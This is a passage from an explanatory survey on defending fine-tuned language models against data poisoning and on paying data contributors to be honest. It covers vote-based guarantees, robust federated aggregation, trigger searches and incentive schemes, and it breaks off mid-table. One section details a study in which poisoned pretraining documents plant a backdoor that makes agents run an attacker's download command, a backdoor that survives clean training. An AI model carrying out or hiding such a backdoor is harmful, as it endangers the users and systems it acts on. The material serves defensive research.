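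Ghitu and Wicker measured how much of an answer the guarantee covers, using 20 models trained on Anthropic's ratings. With one poisoned rating, the basic method guaranteed about the first six tokens on average. With nine, it guaranteed half a token or less, because the gap in votes then has to be at least 19, so all 20 models must agree. The guarantee covered more tokens when it only had to stop poison from producing a particular harmful answer. Even if the model had already begun that answer, they could rule out its continuation for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned rating, and for eight or nine tokens with nine.

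Voting can help even when there is too much poison for any guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker used Fu and colleagues' method to poison 10% of the ratings and make models mention a chosen name or topic. In the worst case, a single model did so 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for a vote among 20 models. One likely reason is that each of the 20 received only a twentieth of the poisoned ratings. If 50 models share 250 poisoned examples, each gets about five, far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn its German backdoor.

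The rule is also conservative, because it assumes that one bad example can completely corrupt a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' internals to measure the most damage that wrong labels can do.

### Splitting by contributor

A guarantee that covers nine bad examples does not protect against a saboteur who supplies 100. If the developer distributes those examples at random, they will reach about 43 of the 50 models. If the developer puts everything from one contributor into the same part of the data, the saboteur can change only one model, however many examples he submits. The same vote of 35 to 15 then protects against nine dishonest contributors instead of nine bad examples.

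This guarantee is based on the number of accounts, so a person with ten accounts can influence ten models and force a tie. Assigning accounts that share a payment address or an employer to the same part of the data would help, if the developer can recognise them.

Splitting by contributor also confines each specialist's knowledge to one model. If two of fifty contributors know children's heart disease and supply 200 examples between them, only two models learn about it, and the other 48 outvote them. Random splitting would give every model about four of those examples, which might be enough to learn something. The developer has to choose between limiting a bad contributor's influence to one model and letting every model learn from a good one.

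### Attackers who watch the training

The voting rule covers a dataset that the developer collects before training. If a chatbot instead learns from user feedback every day, an attacker can see the effect of one submission before sending the next.

Suppose a system keeps a running average of ratings, honest ratings average 5, and 5% of ratings come from an attacker who always gives 10. The average settles near 5.25. An attacker who can see the average and only wants it to be wrong does better by giving 10 when chance has pushed it above 5 and 0 when it has fallen below.

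Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the long-run damage any such attacker can do, even one who sees everything about the training. They assume that each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability. A developer can then choose settings, such as the learning rate, that keep both this limit and the ordinary error low. In image classification tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the limit.

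They worked out the limit only for averages and for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In their test on human feedback, a linear model scored answers for helpfulness, using features from the older language model BERT. They leave fine-tuning a whole language model to future work.

### Combining updates from hospitals

In federated fine-tuning, the server can compare the updates that contributors send. For example, a model might have two weights and six contributors. Four general hospitals send the updates (1.0, 0.1), (1.2, 0.0), (0.8, 0.0) and (1.0, −0.2). A children's hospital, whose patients are different, sends (0.4, 1.6), and a saboteur sends (−6, −4).

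Plain averaging adds up the updates and divides by six, which gives (−0.27, −0.42), so one saboteur has reversed the direction of both changes. In practice, servers often give more weight to contributors with more examples, which helps a saboteur who can overstate how many he has.

The trimmed mean handles each weight separately. The server sorts the six values, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the other four. For the first weight it drops −6 and 1.2 and gets 0.80. For the second it drops −4 and 1.6, which removes the saboteur's value but also the one from the children's hospital.

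Krum picks a single update that lies close to several others. For each update, the server calculates the squared distance to every other one and adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of presumed saboteurs. Here it adds up three. The first general hospital has a total of 0.19, the children's hospital 8.53 and the saboteur about 191. The server uses the first hospital's update, which has the lowest total, and discards the other five.

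FLTrust requires the server to have its own trusted dataset. The server trains on that data to get a reference update, say (1, 0). It scores each contributor by the cosine of the angle between their update and the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and replaces negative scores with 0. It then rescales every update to the length of the reference, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one, and averages the updates using the scores as weights. The saboteur scores 0 and the children's hospital scores 0.24.

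| Rule | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five honest updates | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Average of all six | −0.27 | −0.42 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| FLTrust | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The last three rules all stop this saboteur, but they also lose most of the children's hospital's contribution because they treat an honest update from unusual patients much like an attack. FLTrust can do better if the trusted set includes such patients. With a reference of (0.9, 0.4), the children's hospital's share of the total weight rises from 6% to 15%, still less than the 20% it would have in an equal average of the honest updates.

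A careful saboteur can avoid standing out. If he trains on mostly honest records and adds a few poisoned ones, his update may be closer to the general hospitals' updates than the children's hospital's is, and Krum might even select it.

LoRA adds a complication, because each hospital sends two tables, $B$ and $A$, and only their product changes the model. Suppose each table is a single number. One hospital sends $B=1$ and $A=1$, and another sends $B=-1$ and $A=-1$. Both products are 1, so the hospitals propose the same change to the model. But if the server averages the tables separately, it gets 0 for each and the model doesn't change. A distance rule applied to the separate tables would also treat the two hospitals as far apart. The server can avoid both problems by comparing and combining the products, but it then has to handle much larger tables.

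Some federated systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum. This protects patients' privacy, but without further cryptography the server can't sort, compare or score individual updates.

### Testing the finished model

Tests of a domain model need enough cases on each topic. If a model gives bad advice on 20% of questions about one drug, 14 questions about that drug have a 96% chance of exposing at least one bad answer, but a general exam of 1,000 questions may include none about it. A model that makes no errors on 100 varied cases could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Specialists who didn't contribute to the training data should write the cases and grade the answers, so that the test doesn't repeat the contributors' mistakes.

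Testing a model's outputs won't reveal a backdoor unless the test includes its trigger. Testers could try every possible trigger only if the trigger were very short. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 one-token triggers but 125 trillion three-token triggers, which would take about 4,000 years to try at a thousand tests a second.

A quicker search starts with random tokens and uses the model's gradients to find replacements that make a suspicious output more likely. The tester must first guess what that output might be, such as a certain link or drug. The search can also raise false alarms, since odd strings of tokens sometimes make an unpoisoned model produce bad outputs. It looks for a fixed string, so it may miss other kinds of trigger, such as a biblical style of writing or a type of task.

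An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. The component that Wang and colleagues linked to morally dubious characters could give early warning of broad damage, since it became more active before the model's replies changed. To find a backdoor, the auditor might look for a phrase that a few attention heads weight far more heavily than other words, but this pattern would appear only on inputs that contain the phrase.

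### Training on clean data afterwards

Backdoors can be much harder to remove than the misbehaviour that Epifano's corrected medical answers reduced, because clean examples seldom contain the trigger.

The most thorough recent test is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, planted a backdoor in models during pre-training and then put the models through a full course of clean training.

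They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The roughly 500,000 poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes. Each stated as fact that a file path containing the word "anthropic" calls for a certain command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it, so the attacker can change what the command does at any time.

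The researchers then used only clean data to train the models to carry out tasks on a computer. The training included about 144,000 examples of instructions and answers, 9,369 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. After each stage, they gave the models requests that mentioned such a path and ran each request 32 times. The table shows the averages for three models with 4 billion weights.

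| After this stage | Malicious command in a single try | In at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training | 3.8% | 30.2% |
| Instruction tuning | 48.7% | 92.0% |
| Preference learning | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 92.7% |

Clean instruction tuning made the backdoor far more effective. Before that stage, the model had not learned the conversation format used for the requests, so it could rarely act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. The two later stages had almost no effect on the backdoor. Ordinary tests did not reveal it either, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones and never issued the malicious command on 300 ordinary requests.

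The wording of the poison mattered greatly. When the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command, the final success rate in 32 tries was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding but don't contradict a belief about what a file path requires. If so, clean examples are unlikely to correct a false claim they never mention.

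The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. The rate in 32 tries was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, though even the largest is far smaller than commercial models. With a string of rare punctuation marks as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. In a single run with that trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4%. With either trigger, 250 documents failed in every run. That number was enough for Souly and colleagues to make models produce gibberish, but too few here to make a model issue a particular command after clean training. 凤凰网 adds that the experiment doesn't show that existing commercial agents have such backdoors.

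The study means that a developer of domain models with careful contributors and clean data may still produce a model with a backdoor, inherited from the pre-trained model. It doesn't directly measure how long a contributor's backdoor would last, since a contributor's poisoned data arrives during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) offers other evidence on that, citing the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors that made models write vulnerable code survived later safety training. It also describes a way to refine a backdoored model so that the backdoor better withstands further training. Someone who uploads a finished model or add-on could do this, but not someone who only submits examples.

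Hu and colleagues found that, after instruction tuning, the backdoor worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poison (92.0%) as on those that had (92.2%), which may help testers. Someone testing the agent with real file paths from Anthropic's computers would probably have activated the backdoor without knowing the trigger. A hospital could likewise test a model on its own forms, names and templates before using it. If the tester finds the trigger, further training can pair it with correct behaviour, giving the model counterexamples that ordinary clean data lacks.

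If nobody finds the trigger, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what the agent does, for instance by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. This works because every attack of this kind must end in a command that a program can stop. Bad medical advice is harder to intercept, because someone who doesn't know the right dose can't recognize a wrong one.

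## Can payment make careful, honest data the contributor's best choice?

A developer can look at part of someone's work before paying for it. If a share $f$ of the work is bad and the developer checks $m$ pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one bad piece is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

Ten random checks have an 89% chance of finding a problem when 20% of the work is bad, but only a 10% chance when 1% is bad. At 1%, the developer would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. Random checks are therefore better at catching careless workers, who save little effort unless they are careless often, than saboteurs, who can do damage with 50 poisoned examples among 5,000 (1%). These figures also assume that the checker recognises all bad work. If he recognises only half of it, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding a problem when 20% of the work is bad.

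In the earlier example, a task paid $10 and cost the worker $6 of effort if he was careful and $1 if he clicked at random. Suppose he does 100 of these tasks for $1,000. Clicking at random on a share $f$ of them saves him $500f$ dollars of effort. If the developer checks one randomly chosen task and withholds the whole $1,000 when it is bad, the worker expects to lose $1{,}000f$ dollars, so one check makes careful work the better choice.

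But careful people make mistakes too. If a careful worker gets 10% of tasks wrong, and the developer checks ten tasks and tolerates no errors, the worker has a 65% chance of losing the whole payment. He would expect to earn about $350 for $600 worth of effort, so he should turn the job down.

### A bonus for known answers

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes a milder contract. The annotator always receives a base payment. The company mixes $n$ golden questions, which are tasks with known answers, in with the ordinary tasks. It uses his answers to them to estimate his effort, and pays a bonus if the estimate is above a threshold.

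More golden questions make the estimate of an annotator's effort more precise. If his effort is fixed above the threshold, his chance of failing through bad luck shrinks exponentially as questions are added. But an annotator who chooses his own effort can respond to a more precise test by working closer to the threshold. Suppose each golden question gives a reading of his effort with a standard deviation of 1, and he values avoiding a unit of effort as much as he values the bonus. With 100 questions, he does best to stay 0.166 above the threshold, and he fails 4.8% of the time. With 10,000 questions, a margin of 0.166 would make failure practically impossible, so he cuts it to 0.027 and fails 0.33% of the time.

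In general, the contributor's failure rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. The company's loss from not being able to see the contributor's effort shrinks at least that fast. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces this bound by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues prove that pay in proportion to the average score on the checks does better than the bonus. The loss then shrinks as $1/n$, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter, and no other contract has a faster rate. The bonus's threshold, however, gives the company clearer control over how much effort the annotator makes. These results assume that annotators dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them when their pay depends on luck. Extra questions help by reducing that dependence. For someone who doesn't mind risk, one check is enough, as in the $1,000 example.

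A golden question needs a clear answer, because if careful annotators would disagree on it, an annotator's answer doesn't show whether they were careless. It also has to look like ordinary work, or annotators will be careful only on the golden questions they recognize. The researchers chose the pairs of answers for which a reward model's predicted preference was furthest from 50%. On most of six public datasets, among the 10% of pairs where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions and having experts screen the final set.

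An experiment tested this with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and picked the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For half the people, the golden pairs looked like all the others. For the rest, each golden pair included an instruction to pick a particular answer, which is a common attention check in surveys.

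| | Score on the other seven pairs, both golden pairs right | Score on the other seven pairs, at least one golden pair wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Golden pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking pairs separated good annotators from poor ones a little better, but with 45 people in each half the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone had the same chance of a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

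Many preference questions have no right answer. For these, Liu and colleagues propose showing an annotator the same pair twice and checking whether his answers match. If he has settled opinions and reads everything, he gives the same answer both times. If he reads carefully only 40% of the time and otherwise guesses, he repeats his answer 58% of the time.

However, paying for consistency could slant the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of the annotators rated content an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. In 18.6% of cases, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful. A bonus for consistency might therefore favour people with stricter views.

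### When a chatbot already knows the answers

Annotators often work with an AI assistant that suggests an answer. If the assistant is wrong on a share $p$ of tasks, an annotator who always copies it is right on the rest, so careful work can raise their accuracy by at most $p$. Suppose careful work costs the annotator $5 more per task than copying, and they earn a reward for each right answer. For careful work to be their best choice, the reward must be at least $5/p$ dollars. That is $50 per right answer if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and $500 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

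*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that as the assistant improves, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit under every payment rule that depends only on accuracy. Such rules include golden questions, spot checks and comparisons with other annotators. The proof doesn't rule out growth slower than $1/p$ under some of them. Golden questions chosen because a reward model is certain about them look especially weak, because a chatbot will probably find them easy too. In a field such as medicine, they may also be the questions for which the developer least needed a specialist.

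Yin and colleagues suggest making the assistant give a deliberately wrong answer in a small share $\rho$ of tasks and paying a bonus $b$ to anyone who corrects it. Careful work then raises expected pay by $\rho b$, however good the assistant normally is. If the developer plants an error in one task in twenty and pays $100 for each correction, careful work earns an extra $5 per task on average, just enough to cover its cost. The developer also pays an average of $5 per task in bonuses, instead of nearly $500.

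The planted errors have to resemble real ones. The developer can alter the assistant's answers or reuse old mistakes that annotators have already corrected. If annotators use their own chatbots, the developer can't control the errors and has to find tasks on which chatbots fail, which may distort the mix of tasks in the dataset. In experiments on two existing datasets, the method cut the cost of statistical estimates by about 70% and 80%. However, the annotators were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes.

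### Paying for updates that pass a test

In federated training, the server can test each contributor's update on a trusted set and pay only if it passes. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 100 contributors and two ten-class image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes). The server measured the error, or loss, of every returned model on 200 trusted examples. If the loss was below 2.5, it paid the contributor 10 units and included the model in the average. Taking part cost each contributor 2 units per round.

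The attackers moved every label up by one, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The table shows the final accuracy when half the contributors were attackers.

| Method | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum | 81.6% | 0.33% |
| Test and payment | 96.7% | 80.7% |

Krum's 0.33% accuracy is far below the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would score, though Commey and colleagues describe it as near random. A model that had learned the shifted labels would get almost every answer wrong, so Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, probably selected an attacker's. Krum isn't designed for groups in which half the members are attackers.

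Honest contributors made an average profit of 7.6 to 7.8 units per round out of a possible 8. This implies that the test wrongly rejected about 2% to 4% of their updates.

The test would do much less to stop idlers. If the researchers measured loss in the usual way, as cross-entropy, a model that gives every class a probability of 10% would have a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and pass. A contributor could also send back the server's own model unchanged and, once that model was reasonably good, collect 10 units per round without doing any training. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every contributor has the same costs.

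### What a saboteur stands to gain

Commey and colleagues also prove that poisoning is unprofitable, but they assume the attacker cares only about the server's payment. If a poisoned update passes with probability $q$, his expected profit is $qR - C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ is his cost. This is negative when $q$ is close to zero. The proof leaves out what he gains from the damage itself, the $g$ in the payoff formula at the start.

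Call that gain $B$, and suppose he receives it only if his update passes. Suppose also that every contributor pays a deposit $D$ and forfeits it if his update fails. If honest work always passes and costs the same as sabotage, an honest contributor earns $R - C$ and a saboteur expects

$$q(R+B) - (1-q)D - C$$

Honest work is the better choice if

$$B < \frac{(1-q)(R+D)}{q}$$

With a reward of 10, no deposit and a 5% chance that poisoned data passes the check, the scheme deters anyone who would gain less than 190 from sabotage. This limit falls quickly as poison becomes harder to detect, as the table shows.

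| Chance that poison passes | Limit on $B$ with no deposit | Limit on $B$ with a deposit of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 40 | 400 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A well-made backdoor belongs in the bottom row because ordinary trusted examples don't contain its trigger. If it always passes the check, no reward or deposit will deter someone who gains anything from planting it. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

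The condition also assumes that the saboteur could do honest work instead. Someone with no real data doesn't have that option, so he would compare sabotage with staying away. With a cost of 2, a 5% chance of passing and no deposit, he would choose sabotage if the damage were worth more than 30 to him, well below the limit of 190. Raising the reward would make sabotage more attractive to him, because he collects the reward whenever he passes.

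Deposits are a better deterrent, but they hurt honest contributors when the test makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 4% of their updates, a deposit of 90 lowers their average profit from 7.6 to 4. A children's hospital with unusual patients would lose money if the test rejected more than 8% of its updates.

People who live on task payments may not have money for a deposit, but the developer can get a similar effect by holding back part of their pay until later checks. *DICE* (2026), a decentralised scheme for customising pre-trained models, combines the two approaches for its validators, who earn rewards for verification work. It locks their deposits and rewards until they complete a set number of further tasks without being caught cheating, and it can destroy the deposits of those who are caught.

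A contributor can gain from a worse model without being malicious. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes companies that train a model together while competing for customers. A company that shares good data improves its rivals' models and may lose market share, so it has a reason to hold data back.

The paper also argues that unless the developer can verify quality, a truthful mechanism has to leave all contributors equally well off. A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is best for each contributor when the others are honest. If it left owners of good data better off than owners of poor data, anyone who could pass off poor data as good would do so, and the mechanism would not be truthful.

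### Paying for agreement without known answers

A developer may have no trusted dataset to check contributions against. If it has one that is unrepresentative, contributors who expect their data to be tested against it may slant their data to match. Peer prediction avoids both problems by comparing each contributor's reports with those of other contributors.

Paying people only for agreeing with each other encourages them to give the most common answer. Suppose 10% of all reports on skin lesions are "malignant". A doctor sees a lesion that looks malignant to her. She thinks there is a 40% chance that another doctor will call it malignant, which is four times the usual rate but still less than half. If she earns $1 for agreeing with him, reporting "benign" earns her 60 cents on average, while reporting "malignant" earns her 40.

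*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) corrects for this by paying more for agreement on rare answers. In its simplest form, it pays \$1 divided by the answer's usual share of reports, so agreeing on "malignant" pays \$10 and agreeing on "benign" pays \$1.11. When a lesion looks malignant to the doctor, she now expects \$4 if she answers "malignant" and 67 cents if she answers "benign". When a lesion looks benign to her, she expects the other doctor to answer "benign" about 93% of the time, so the honest answer again pays more, at \$1.04 against 67 cents.

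Someone who answers without looking earns \$1 on average, whatever he says, while a doctor who looks earns \$1.33. The developer can subtract the dollar and multiply the remaining 33 cents until it compensates her for her effort.

This works if seeing a malignant lesion raises a contributor's estimate of how often others will report "malignant" by a larger factor than it raises her estimate for any other report. That condition may not hold for the two specialists in children's heart disease on a project with 48 generalists. If they know that the generalists share a misconception, finding the right answer doesn't make them expect anyone else to give it, and repeating the misconception may pay better. Faltings and colleagues also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that nobody colludes.

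*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models' written answers. It scores each answer by how much it helps a judge model predict the other participants' answers.

### Comparing whole datasets

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the idea from single answers to datasets. Suppose a drug helps either 80% or 20% of patients, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Two hospitals each have the record of one patient. Writing $\theta$ for the drug's unknown success rate, the score is the logarithm of

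$$\sum_\theta \frac{p(\theta \mid D_1)\,p(\theta \mid D_2)}{p(\theta)}$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the hospitals' data. A hospital whose patient improved gives the 80% rate a probability of 0.8. If both patients improved, the sum is $(0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 1.36$, and the score is 0.31. If only one improved, the sum is 0.64 and the score is −0.45.

Suppose the first hospital's patient improved. The hospital then believes there is a 0.68 probability that the second hospital's patient improved too. The table shows the first hospital's expected score for four possible submissions if the second hospital is honest.

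| Submission | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The true record | 0.066 |
| Four copies of the true record | 0.028 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| A false record of no improvement | −0.205 |

Copying the record lowers the score because it makes the hospital's data look more conclusive than it is. The score for honest data, averaged over all the data the hospitals might have, equals the mutual information between their datasets, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. Tampering can't raise this average if the other hospital is honest.

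The mechanism rescales the scores so that no payment is negative. If each hospital must submit exactly one record, a match then earns the maximum payment and a mismatch earns nothing. An honest hospital can expect to earn 68% of the maximum, while a fraudster with no patients who invents a record can expect 50%. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that people with no data can make money this way, and that fake accounts make the problem worse. They assume in their proof that the buyer can verify identities, which platforms such as Outlier have found hard.

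The buyer also needs a formula for how the data arise, which is possible for a drug's success rate, but nobody can write one for 5,000 free-text medical answers. All the datasets must be independent of each other given the unknown quantity, and they aren't if two hospitals share patients.

Some changes to the data don't affect the score, because it depends only on what the data imply about $\theta$. If $\theta$ is the drug's overall success rate, a hospital can swap its patients' ages or insert a trigger phrase into their notes without losing pay. Chen, Shen and Zheng write that the score may also miss altered values when $\theta$ is the mean of normally distributed measurements. This appears to be a mistake. If the prior and the measurement error both have variance 1 and each side has one measurement, a side that misreports its measurement by $d$ lowers its expected score by $d^2/12$.

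### A comparison that works on text

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that compares datasets through features, which are numbers computed from each example, such as the length of an answer. The mechanism picks one answer at random from the other contributors' data. In one example, this answer has 100 words, and 40% of their remaining answers are no longer than that. If 42% of a contributor's answers are that short, his penalty is the squared difference between the two shares, $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. If he has padded his submission with short machine-written answers and his share is 70%, the penalty is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The mechanism averages such penalties over many features. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard way of comparing two samples, adds up similar squared differences.

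In the exact version of the mechanism, the developer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible distribution of the data. The mechanism uses the contributor's data to make the best possible forecast of the share in everyone else's data. False data would make that forecast worse and raise his penalty, so honesty is his best choice when the others are honest. More honest data improves the forecast, so he also has a reason to contribute more.

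A simpler version needs no prior and compares the shares directly, as in the example. If it compares $n_1$ examples on the contributor's side with $n_2$ on the other, his expected penalty for honest data is at most

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

No penalty can fall below zero, so the contributor can't gain more than this by lying. The developer can lower this limit by adding some of the other contributors' data to the contributor's own before the comparison.

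Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset, using 768 features from a small language model. Twenty contributors had 2,500 questions each, and one doubled the size of his submission by adding sentences written by a small Llama model. This raised his average penalty from 0.00003 to 0.0005. The padded data also scored worse on three standard statistical tests. But in a simpler simulation with yes-or-no data, contributors could improve their score on each of those tests by adding invented records, while the exact version of the new mechanism penalised them for doing so.

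The penalties are tiny on a scale that runs up to 1. If a contributor were paid \$1,000 minus \$1,000 times his penalty, the machine-written sentences would cost him 47 cents. The developer could multiply the differences, but that would also multiply the effect of luck.

Poisoning may cost a contributor even less. If 50 of his 2,500 examples are poisoned, they can move any share by at most two percentage points, which adds at most 0.0004 to his expected penalty. The actual increase is probably much smaller, because a poisoned example can resemble a clean one in nearly every feature. And if the features described questions and answers separately, he could shuffle all his answers among his questions without any penalty.

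Clinton and colleagues note that no single way of choosing the features is always best. They also assume that all the data comes from the same distribution, so a children's hospital could earn less for honest records than a general hospital.

### Peers who copy the same chatbot

All these forms of peer prediction make honesty the best choice only if the other contributors are honest. In the skin-lesion example, a group of doctors could agree to call every lesion malignant and collect \$10 for each match, at least until the platform updated the usual share of "malignant" reports.

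People who paste answers from the same chatbot can have this effect even if they have never met. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this by having the developer label the tasks with a chatbot too. The mechanism then groups the tasks by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two people agree on the same task and subtracts how often one person's answer to one task matches the other's answer to a different task.

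Suppose the chatbot prefers answer A in 100 comparisons, while two careful people both prefer A in the same 70 and B in the other 30. They agree on every task. Their answers to different tasks match by chance $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, so their score is $1 - 0.58 = 0.42$. If two people copy the chatbot instead, they both answer A every time. Their answers always match, even on different tasks, so their score is $1 - 1 = 0$.

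Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. Under the new method, a randomly chosen original labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% under four other methods. In nine out of ten simulated crowds, the figure was at least 77% for the new method. The equivalent minimum for the other methods was 40% to 45%, below the 50% expected by chance.

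The developer's chatbot has to resemble the one the cheats use. When the researchers used different models for the two, the copied answers often still had much in common with honest ones, so cheats could still earn something. Careful people's scores also shrink as chatbots improve. If they disagree with the chatbot on only 1% of tasks instead of 30%, their score falls from 0.42 to 0.02, and the developer has to pay about 20 times as much per point to reward the same effort. Yin and colleagues found the same problem with pay for accuracy.

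A contributor can also cheat by working out his own answers and blending them with a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues prove that some blends can score higher than honest answers if the developer's labels don't account for everything the cheaters' chatbots have in common. They consider this unrealistic for people who want to save effort, because blending takes more work than answering honestly. A saboteur doesn't mind the extra work, and he may not need to blend anything, because he loses only a small part of his score if he answers honestly except on the 2% of tasks that concern one drug.

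## Can contributors be paid by how much their data improves the model?

With golden questions and peer prediction, a developer pays contributors for signs of good work. The developer could instead pay them according to an estimate of how much their data improved the model, which researchers call data valuation. This would reward effort without anyone having to observe it, and would pay most for data that nobody else can supply. However, the estimates take a lot of computation or are noisy, and contributors can learn to exploit them.

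### Retraining without one contributor

A developer can test a person's whole contribution as it would a single example, by retraining without it. If a model trained on the data of group $S$ scores $v(S)$ on a trusted set, and $N$ is the group of all contributors, then contributor $i$'s leave-one-out value is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A project with fifty contributors needs 51 training runs, one on all the data and one leaving out each contributor, which is practical for a small LoRA add-on. But each contributor's effect is small, and chance variation in the test results can be larger. Suppose a specialist's data raises accuracy by 0.2 points and the developer pays \$5,000 a point, so the specialist should earn \$1,000. If exactly one of the two models, trained with and without that data, is right on 50 of 1,000 test questions, chance in the choice of questions typically shifts the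 measured difference by 0.7 points, or \$3,500. Reducing that error to \$500 would take about 50,000 questions.

Training is also random, because the order of the examples affects the result. To measure the true effect of each of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

Leave-one-out also fails when contributors supply the same data. Suppose Ann and Ben hold identical data that raises accuracy by 10 points. If either is removed, the model still has the other's copy, so each contribution is valued at zero. Neither is paid, even though the developer gets the 10-point gain.

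### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, avoids this by imagining that contributors join one at a time. A contributor's value is the average amount he adds over all possible orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $S$ is the group that joined before $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. Ann adds 10 points if she joins before Ben and nothing if she joins after him, so each gets 5.

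*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The contributors' values add up to the model's total improvement. Contributors whose data has the same effect get the same amount. A contributor whose data adds a fixed amount to every group gets that amount. A contributor's values on two tests add up to their value on the combined test.

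An exact calculation requires training and scoring a model for every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors would require about a thousand models and fifty about $10^{15}$, so developers instead sample random orders in which to add contributors' data. Even 100 orders of fifty people would take up to 5,000 training runs. For preference data, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that trains one model per source and uses the mathematics of preference training to calculate the scores of combinations of sources.

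Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they are a poor guide to which data to keep because two copies of the same dataset can both have high values. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that its selection method substantially outperformed picking the data with the highest Shapley values. Its experiments included fine-tuning Llama-2-7B.

### Estimating influence from one training run

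Influence scores, which developers also use as filters, avoid the retraining. The simplest version just multiplies two gradients, while the full formula also corrects for the curvature of the error:

$$I(z,t) = \nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla L(t)$ are the gradients of the error on a training example $z$ and a test example $t$. $H$ is a table of how the gradient of the training error changes as each weight changes. It has a row and a column for every weight, or $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights, so practical methods approximate it. Adding up the scores of a contributor's examples gives an estimate of the value of their data.

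Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured how accurate such estimates are. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times, leaving out random parts of the data each time. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual changes on 50 test items, where 1 would mean that a method ranked the changes perfectly.

| Method | How it works | Correlation |
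|---|---|---|
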